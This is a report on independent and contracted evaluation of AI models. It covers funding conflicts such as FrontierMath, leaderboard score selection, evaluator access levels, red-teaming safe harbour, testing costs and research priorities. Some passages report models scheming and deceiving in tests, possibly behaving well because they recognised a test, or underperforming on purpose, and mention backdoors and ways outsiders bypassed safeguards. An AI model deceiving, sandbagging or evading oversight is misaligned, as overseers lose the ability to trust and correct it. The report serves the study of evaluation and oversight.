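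Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and they more often had adequate blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment). The standard checks for bias don't detect whatever produces the favourable results. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak alternative in an otherwise excellent trial.

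The review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, which is a stronger claim than its evidence allows. Companies may fund trials of drugs that already look promising, and those trials would succeed more often even without any bias. The review also counts studies that manufacturers carried out themselves as "sponsored", so its ratios combine the effect of paying an outsider with the effect of testing one's own product.

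The degree of company involvement may matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Results were also more favourable in trials with at least one author from industry. Again, companies may be most involved in the trials they expect to succeed.

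*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of additives in infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But only 11 of the trials had non-industry funding, so the review could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 with non-industry funding (64%). The ratio of these percentages is about 1.26, which is within Cochrane's range for conclusions.

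Of the medical findings, the lower agreement between results and conclusions probably applies best to AI. Developers often summarise an outside evaluation in their own system card, which is another point at which the wording can become milder. Readers can guard against this by reading the evaluator's own report, if there is one.

The direction of any bias is less predictable in AI than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and safe. An AI developer may want a high score in mathematics, which helps to sell the model, but a low score on a test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, because a high one might delay the release. In the two best-documented AI disputes, the developers wanted high scores.

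### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original problems that would take professional mathematicians hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

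A contractor who had worked on the FrontierMath benchmark complained about its funding in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email each other about the problems, to prevent leaks to AI companies. Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying for the problems and would receive most of the solutions.

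Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, and it hadn't named the lab. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

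Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set (problems whose answers no developer would have). Epoch could test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. According to the post, the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so Epoch could have told them more than it did.

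There is no sign that Epoch altered a result to please OpenAI. OpenAI itself had tested o3. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

The more serious concern was OpenAI's access to the problems. Several commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. A promise not to train on the data would not prevent this. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to verify this. If a foundation had funded the benchmark, probably no developer would have received the solutions.

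Epoch AI has since become more open about such arrangements. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its current page for the hardest problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Funders*, Epoch commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems in 2026. The pilot of that newer project received money from Schmidt Sciences.

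In June 2026, Epoch AI also released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. So many errors may well have distorted the scores of every developer's models, and independent funding would not necessarily have prevented the errors.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is the public leaderboard of the company LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score.

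*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had let a few developers test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

This practice can raise a published score even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true level. A developer that publishes only that score makes its model look about 20 points better than it is.

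| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Chance that the best score is over 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 3 | 8 points | 40% |
| 10 | 15 points | 82% |
| 27 | 20 points | 99% |

The figure of 10 points of noise is invented, and Meta's versions probably differed in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead was real. More votes also reduce the noise, and a developer could remove the inflation by testing the winner again and publishing only the new score. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The table suggests that a limit of three without full publication would still leave an advantage of about 8 points.

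Private versions also collect more votes and prompts, which developers can use as training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in one experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more data can therefore learn what Arena's voters like without necessarily building a better model in general.

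Many of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. They raised this in November 2024, and Arena responded the next month with a public policy committing it to show models at a consistent rate, but the authors say the disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting the public try models still in development. They suggest the problems may have come from a series of small concessions to large developers rather than a plan to favour them.

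LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025, several months after the period in the study, so that income cannot explain the policy. A leaderboard without the best-known models would attract few visitors, so large developers may have had influence without paying for it.

Developers can select among contracted researchers' results in the same way. A company that commissions several evaluations and publishes the most flattering one benefits from chance, just as a company with several private versions does. This can happen even if no evaluator is biased, and the evaluators may not know about each other.

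### Unfavourable findings

Evaluators that work with developers do publish findings that are unwelcome to those developers. Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 was capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against its developer's intentions. Apollo also advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often in tests, and Anthropic included this advice in the model's system card.

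It is unclear whether the developers paid Apollo in either case. OpenAI says it reviewed the o1 report before publication. It offers to pay all its assessors but doesn't say whether Apollo accepted. The two reports show that an evaluator can criticise a developer's model while depending on that developer for access, but they don't establish that an evaluator would do so while being paid by the developer.

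Developers sometimes act on criticism as well. After the outside review of its gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. A developer can fairly easily admit a problem in an early version or an unfinished experiment, because it can report the fix at the same time. Developers probably find it harder to accept bad news about a finished product shortly before release.

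Some evaluators also benefit from alarming results. A group known for catching deceptive models may attract more attention and donations when it catches another. Evidence that agents deceive people could help Apollo sell its monitoring products, although its reports on o1 and Claude Opus 4 predate that business.

A few critical reports are weak evidence that payment has no effect. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories did report some violations. Where Duflo and colleagues could compare readings directly under the old system, about 16% of the auditors' readings were over the legal limit, while 44% of the back-check readings were. Someone who had seen only the auditors' reports might have taken those violations as proof that the auditors were independent.

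## What can each kind of evaluator see and test?

Even an honest and unpaid evaluator can miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives it too little access to the model. In many outside tests, evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect or modify the model's internals, such as its weights. How much an evaluator can see depends more on whether it has an access agreement than on its funding. An access agreement is a contract that gives the evaluator non-public access or information, usually in exchange for confidentiality.

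### Why black-box tests can miss problems

Casper, Kolt and colleagues compared the methods that each kind of access allows in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on which inputs they think of. These tests may never reveal a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger).

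An AI product usually combines a model with filters, and a black-box test covers both at once. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters because anyone who gets past the filter can use the model without that protection. Developers who know the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

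White-box access helps with some of these problems. Gradients show how small changes to an input would change the output, so an evaluator can search for harmful prompts systematically instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An evaluator with the training data can check, for instance, whether the model saw the test questions during training.

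Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. Google had the opposite interest when it lobbied the EU on its AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the same test works on models of any design, with less risk of leaks. This is compatible with the view that some questions need more access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

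### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The researchers designed the levels to fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining exactly what that means.

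Each level includes everything in the one before it. For each level, the last two rows give an example of a question that evaluators can investigate and one that they cannot settle.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, early versions, a version without safety training, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses | Full access to internals and filters |
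| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Deployment settings, detailed internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Can investigate | Does the model help with a cyberattack when its safeguards are off? | Does a little extra training bring out a hidden ability? | Do its internals suggest that it is underperforming on purpose? |
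| Cannot settle | Would extra training bring out a hidden ability? | Do its internals suggest that it is underperforming on purpose? | What harm will it do once millions of people use it? |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator more access than an ordinary customer has. The evaluator can switch off the filters and read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, so it can often tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. But the information the evaluator gets may be hard to check. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and an evaluator can rely on that kind of assurance only as far as it can trust the company.

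Token probabilities, which come with AL2, make rare behaviour much easier to measure. If a harmful answer is four tokens long and the model gives each token a 10% probability after the ones before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator with only black-box access would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can feed in the answer and calculate its probability in a single run. The result covers only that exact wording, and real answers are much longer, but the method saves time when access is brief.

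At AL3, evaluators can also study activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. They can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany lying. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived people in its tests, but raised the concern that the model may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A probe could provide evidence about this but not proof, since the pattern it has learned may accompany other things too.

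In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). Some evaluations did not reach AL1. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 working days that the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can't easily design new ones or repeat the ones that failed. Over 20 working days, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may end up testing a version that differs from the released one.

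Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a list of weaknesses in its filters would help attackers. Evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that let evaluators study the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, and some of it has precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores.

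### Testing without an access agreement

Researchers without an agreement mostly test released products, where the safeguards are on and usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials. The company can also change or withdraw a model during a study, so nobody can repeat the work. These researchers' one advantage over pre-deployment evaluators is that they test the system people use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found. Some outsiders got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and others removed the safeguards by fine-tuning models through the companies' own interfaces.

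Open-weight models allow much more, because a researcher with enough computing power can keep the same version indefinitely and use every white-box method on it. Much of the evidence that these methods work comes from such models. The licence may still set conditions. In early 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

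Many researchers don't own suitable hardware, so they pay a hosting company to run the model, and the host can distort the results. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same tests on the same open weights through three hosts and got scores of 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The first host accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed 13. The second cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised a limit of 262,144. The researchers ran the tests only once per host, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who used only the first host could easily have blamed the model for the host's limits.

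Findings on open-weight models may not apply to closed ones. The developer of a closed model may have used different training data and safety training, and usually puts filters around the finished product. But Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that similar systems often share flaws. An attack that works on an open-weight model can suggest what to test on a closed one, though researchers still have to run the test. Reassuring results are less useful. For example, if an open-weight model never deceives its users, researchers can infer very little about a closed model with different abilities.

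### Terms of service and account bans

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited attempts to bypass a product's safeguards. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, although they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers affected, so readers cannot judge how serious the violations were.

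In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and the unrefunded suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars.

Researchers may also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids circumventing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers respond by choosing milder topics, such as harmful text rather than harmful images, or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it may understate the problem by leaving out those who gave up before they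 started.

The paper splits the safe harbour into a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise about accounts. Under the technical promise, the company would try not to suspend good-faith researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

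One objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what someone did, so a person who broke the rules would lose it. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether suspicious activity is research. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body review appeals.

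When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether research was in good faith, so their promises offered researchers little protection in a dispute. OpenAI had widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A company cannot promise that the state will not prosecute researchers, and a promise not to ban them doesn't give them access to unreleased models or to a model's internals.

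Longpre and Appel presented a follow-up proposal in 2025, with 34 authors and contributors from organisations including Google and Microsoft. It deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. Researchers often don't know whom to tell, or they tell only one company when other companies' models have the same flaw. The proposal includes a standard form for recording the system, how to reproduce the flaw and, for harmful outputs, how often they appear. A central office would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Under the proposal, companies would also accept anonymous reports and pay people who find safety flaws, since existing reward schemes often cover only security.

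### Researcher access programmes

Some developers give free or subsidised use of their models to researchers who apply. OpenAI has a Researcher Access Program and Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer credits for cloud computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compared their published terms as of December 2025. None of the programmes renewed automatically, so researchers had to apply again for each project or when their credits ran out. OpenAI did not disclose how long its support lasts, and it decides whether to grant more.

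None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still applied to participants, so joining a programme does not by itself give researchers a safe harbour.

These programmes mainly help researchers pay for testing, and a researcher with free credits may still see no more than a paying customer does. For example, the African research community Masakhane created the Uhura benchmark by having human translators put two English question sets into six African languages. It then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could see only inputs and outputs, and the companies could withdraw access at any time.

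Selection can also be unfair. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies often did not notify rejected applicants, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get selected. This impression is weak evidence of favouritism, but applicants cannot rule it out if a company gives no reasons for its decisions.

### What testing costs

A small comparison of released models can be cheap. Stenstrom and colleagues tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading charts and querying databases. Their employer, Iterate.ai, paid $245.99 for model use, which is about $22 to run one system through all the tasks, or 17 cents per task. That excludes the work of writing the tasks. Iterate.ai took no free credits or discounts from the companies whose systems it tested, so the researchers were independent of those companies in this sense.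 But Iterate.ai sells business AI and competes with some of them.

Testing AI agents costs more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a Princeton project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 after further runs, with a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight of the benchmarks.

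These figures cover few repetitions. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents try every task five times, which better shows how much their results vary. Repeating an $800 evaluation five times would cost about $4,000 per agent, or $40,000 for ten agents.

The hardest tests cost far more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution counts only if it costs $300 or less at the model's normal prices, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Testing a model that used the full $300 on every problem would cost $20,400. Testing eleven such models, the number in Iterate.ai's comparison, would cost $224,400, about 900 times as much as that comparison.

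| Test | Cost of model use | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterate.ai's office tasks | $245.99 | 11 systems, 128 tasks each, one run |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, 21,730 attempts |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Up to $20,400 per model | 68 problems with a limit of $300 each |

A spending limit makes models easier to compare, but a model that cannot solve a problem for $300 might solve it for $3,000. Outsiders also often lack the information to repeat other people's successes. The accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, says that people who announce mathematical results by AI often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing power they used. If a company succeeds after thousands of expensive attempts and reports only the last one, an outside group may not know what budget it would need to check the claim.

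### Who is priced out and who is shut out

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is control over what to test and how, and over the computers, data, money and models the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide those resources, including who is eligible and how long the support lasts. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the model. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets, publish its findings and continue its work without anyone else's approval.

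The researchers applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects about Africa and to three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. The table shows four of the cases.

| Project | Who designed the test? | Who controlled the resources? | Independence of the African researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhura | Masakhane | AI companies | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition (Uganda) | Sunbird AI | Sunbird AI, with a grant | High |
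| SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets (South Africa) | South African universities | The universities | High |
| Joint test of AI agents in 2025 | Singapore and the UK, with tasks from Kenya and others | Singapore and the UK | Minimal |

Only the Ugandan and South African studies in the table reached high independence. In both, the researchers designed the test and controlled the resources. The paper acknowledges that this link between control and independence is partly built into its definitions, because an evaluator that cannot run its own tests does not count as fully independent. It also treats grants generously, counting a grant as the evaluator's own resource because a provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, even though the funder may decline to renew it.

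Price is a barrier for many groups. Developers charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency makes the same test more expensive. Users of languages that models handle poorly also pay more for the same useful output. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support.

But some useful research is affordable. Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. The South African team had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans ran on a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals collected scans for that study, but no African institution took part in its design or analysis, and cheaper hardware would not have changed that.

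Even members of an official network can be left out of running the tests. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. The public reports describe Kenya's role in two exercises and don't show it running a model in either. They also don't show Canada running one, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The two institutes may have agreed to specialise in other work, such as translation and analysis.

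Evaluators cannot test an unreleased closed model without the developer's permission, whatever their budget. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the paper reports access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary one. Their findings can influence how a developer fixes a released model, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it.

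## Which questions get asked, and who decides?

Evaluators with enough access and money still have to choose what to test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines which social questions get answered. It compares 186 reports that developers published with their models to 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders.

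### Who tests for social impacts?

The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A developer's report received 0 if it left a topic out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The scores measure how much detail a source gives, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

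These averages exaggerate the gap. The researchers scored every developer's report on all seven topics, so each omission lowered the average, whereas an outside paper on bias was not marked down for omitting carbon emissions. They also accepted only peer-reviewed outside papers, which usually explain their methods. Only 61 of the 186 release reports mention bias, but the quarterly averages in the paper imply that those 61 scored about 2.1. Developers who report on bias tend to give real results, and the larger problem is that most release reports leave it out.

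| Topic | Developers' release reports that mention it | Outside results in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

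The last column counts results rather than studies, so an outside paper that tests ten models adds ten to it. Even so, outsiders concentrate on sensitive content, which makes up about half of their results. Sensitive content is also the topic that developers mention most often. Developers' staff told the researchers that toxic output can embarrass a company and is easier to measure than most other social effects.

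Outsiders can test a released chatbot for bias without its developer's help, but they need the developer to tell them how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, and for what pay. Estimating the chatbot's environmental impact also requires knowing how much computing power was used and where the data centre is. A developer that doesn't publish this information largely prevents others from answering questions about labour and environmental impact.

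Developers used to publish more about the environmental cost of their models. The average score fell from 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. A different mix of developers could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. The average score for bias has been less steady. It fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and was back at 1.09 in the third.

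To learn about motives, the researchers interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product or affects business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. The interviews are better evidence about motives than the scores, but the interviewees were few and anonymous, and readers cannot connect their remarks to any particular company.

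The study does not compare contracted with independent researchers. It counts anyone other than a model's developer as a third party, including rival developers who compared the model with their own, and it does not record who funded the work. It also leaves out joint reports with developers by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. This exclusion suggests that the evaluators who work most closely with developers rarely study social impacts.

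The paper discloses that some of its authors helped build or evaluate models in the sample. Several work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, whose reports averaged 0.43 and 0.61, compared with 1.30 for Google, so there is no obvious sign that they favoured their own organisations.

### What developers ask outsiders to test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) draws on the practices of the forum's member companies to list three functions that developers want outside evaluators to serve. The last two columns of the table are an inference from the paper's definitions.

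| Function | What the evaluator does | Who sets the question? | Who picks the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | The developer | The developer |
| Robustness | Checks a safety claim with different tests, or attacks the safeguards | The developer, by making the claim | The evaluator |
| Supplementation | Provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks | The developer | Both |

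Confirmation can be very useful. A reviewer might notice that a hacking test mostly measures skill at puzzles, or that a biology test covers general microbiology but little about weapons. But the reviewer is limited to the questions the developer chose. If the developer never asked whether its chatbot makes lonely people more isolated, the reviewer has no result to confirm.

OpenAI's three forms of outside testing fit these functions fairly well. Its methodology reviews are a kind of confirmation, its open-ended evaluations test robustness, and its sessions with subject experts supplement the company's own knowledge. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. These have little to do with the seven topics in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, apart from privacy, which hacking may threaten indirectly.

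This narrow scope follows from the purpose of the tests. Many developers have safety frameworks, documents that commit them to extra safeguards once a model can help someone cause severe harm, such as by developing biological weapons. The outside assessments that the forum describes support those frameworks. The forum's report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing, general performance tests and legal compliance checks.

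Developers also decide when to bring in an outside evaluator and how deep the assessment should go. According to the Frontier Model Forum, targeted confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might benefit from both confirmation and robustness tests. But the developer's own tests usually determine how close the model appears to be. If those tests make the model seem further from the threshold than it is, it may get only targeted confirmation when it also needs robustness tests.

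OpenAI does consult outsiders about some present harms. It has a network of physicians and a council on well-being and AI to guide its work on mental health. These are advisory groups, so the public can't learn from their existence how often a given model harms someone's mental health.

### What foundations pay to find out

Foundations can fund work on questions that no developer has asked, but they have their own priorities. In a call for proposals open until April 2025, Open Philanthropy sought new benchmarks, research on the science of evaluation, and better ways to give outside evaluators access. The grants offered were typically between $200,000 and $5 million, over six months to two years.

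Open Philanthropy required benchmark proposals to test AI agents on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, undermining human oversight or carrying out cyberattacks. The tasks had to be hard even for the best human experts, and ideally take them days. It wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests can only rule out a risk, when a model does badly.

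Applicants could propose other abilities if they explained how these might lead to a catastrophe. Someone with a benchmark for racial bias in hiring would have struggled to meet that condition. The part of the call on the science of evaluation was more open, because it accepted research on ordinary abilities if the methods might also work for dangerous ones.

The foundation's earlier call, from November 2023, covered AI agents more generally and was not limited to catastrophic risks, so its focus narrowed within about a year and a half. Open Philanthropy explained that some of the relevant tests had become too easy for the newest models and that others covered only some of the dangers.

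These choices also affected government testing. Open Philanthropy names LAB-Bench (a set of biology research questions), Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and METR's tasks as examples of work funded through the 2023 call. The British and American government institutes used all three when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. At least four of the research questions in the later call, in turn, come from a list that the British institute had written for academics, so government and philanthropy shared ideas even though their funding was separate.

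### What governments want to know

Governments can change what an evaluator studies by changing its mandate. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is no public record of whether any AI company asked for this restriction.

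In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published that September, reflects these instructions. It compared the Chinese company's models with American ones on performance, cost and security, and tested how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. DeepSeek would have been very unlikely to commission such an evaluation, and CAISI didn't need its permission because the weights were public. But the US government was promoting American AI abroad, so it had an interest in an unfavourable result. Public funding may therefore introduce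 political interests, even though it frees an evaluator from the developer's commercial ones.

The British institute has kept testing unreleased models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, since its name changed. Security was important in its work before then. While it was still the Safety Institute, it asked for new evaluations of "extreme risks from frontier AI".

### University research and the pace of releases

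University researchers usually have more freedom to choose a subject than any of the evaluators above. But they need publications, and a new test is generally easier to publish than the results of an old one on another model. This probably helps explain why academics create so many benchmarks while few groups keep the results up to date.

The pace of releases makes this worse. Reuel and colleagues' sample contains 133 models released in the two years to June 2025, and Open Philanthropy's longest grants last about two years. A student who starts a thesis on one model may finish it after the developer has replaced that model several times. The study appeared in November 2025, shortly after data collection ended, but the conference that accepted it took place in 2026. Posting papers online before peer review avoids some of this delay but doesn't shorten the research.

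A method for measuring bias can stay useful long after the first model it was tried on is no longer in use. Universities are therefore better placed to develop tests than to evaluate each new model before release, which would also require access to it.

Academics and other outsiders also favor popular models. Most of the outside results in the study concern American models, followed by Chinese ones. Google's models have 242 results, and those of Genmo, a small video company, have one. Reuel and colleagues think this mostly reflects how many people use each model. Setting priorities by usage is sensible, but people who rely on a less common model, perhaps because it works in their language, may find no independent tests of it.

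### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

Two randomised trials show that the choice of question can matter as much as the answer. Both measured what people achieve with AI, while most evaluations measure what a model does alone.

METR ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

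The researchers measured the percentage change in average task time when programmers used AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time increased by 19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

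The slowdown in the raw data is even larger, at 34%. The tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the programmers' own estimates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. The programmers reported their own working times, but the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings.

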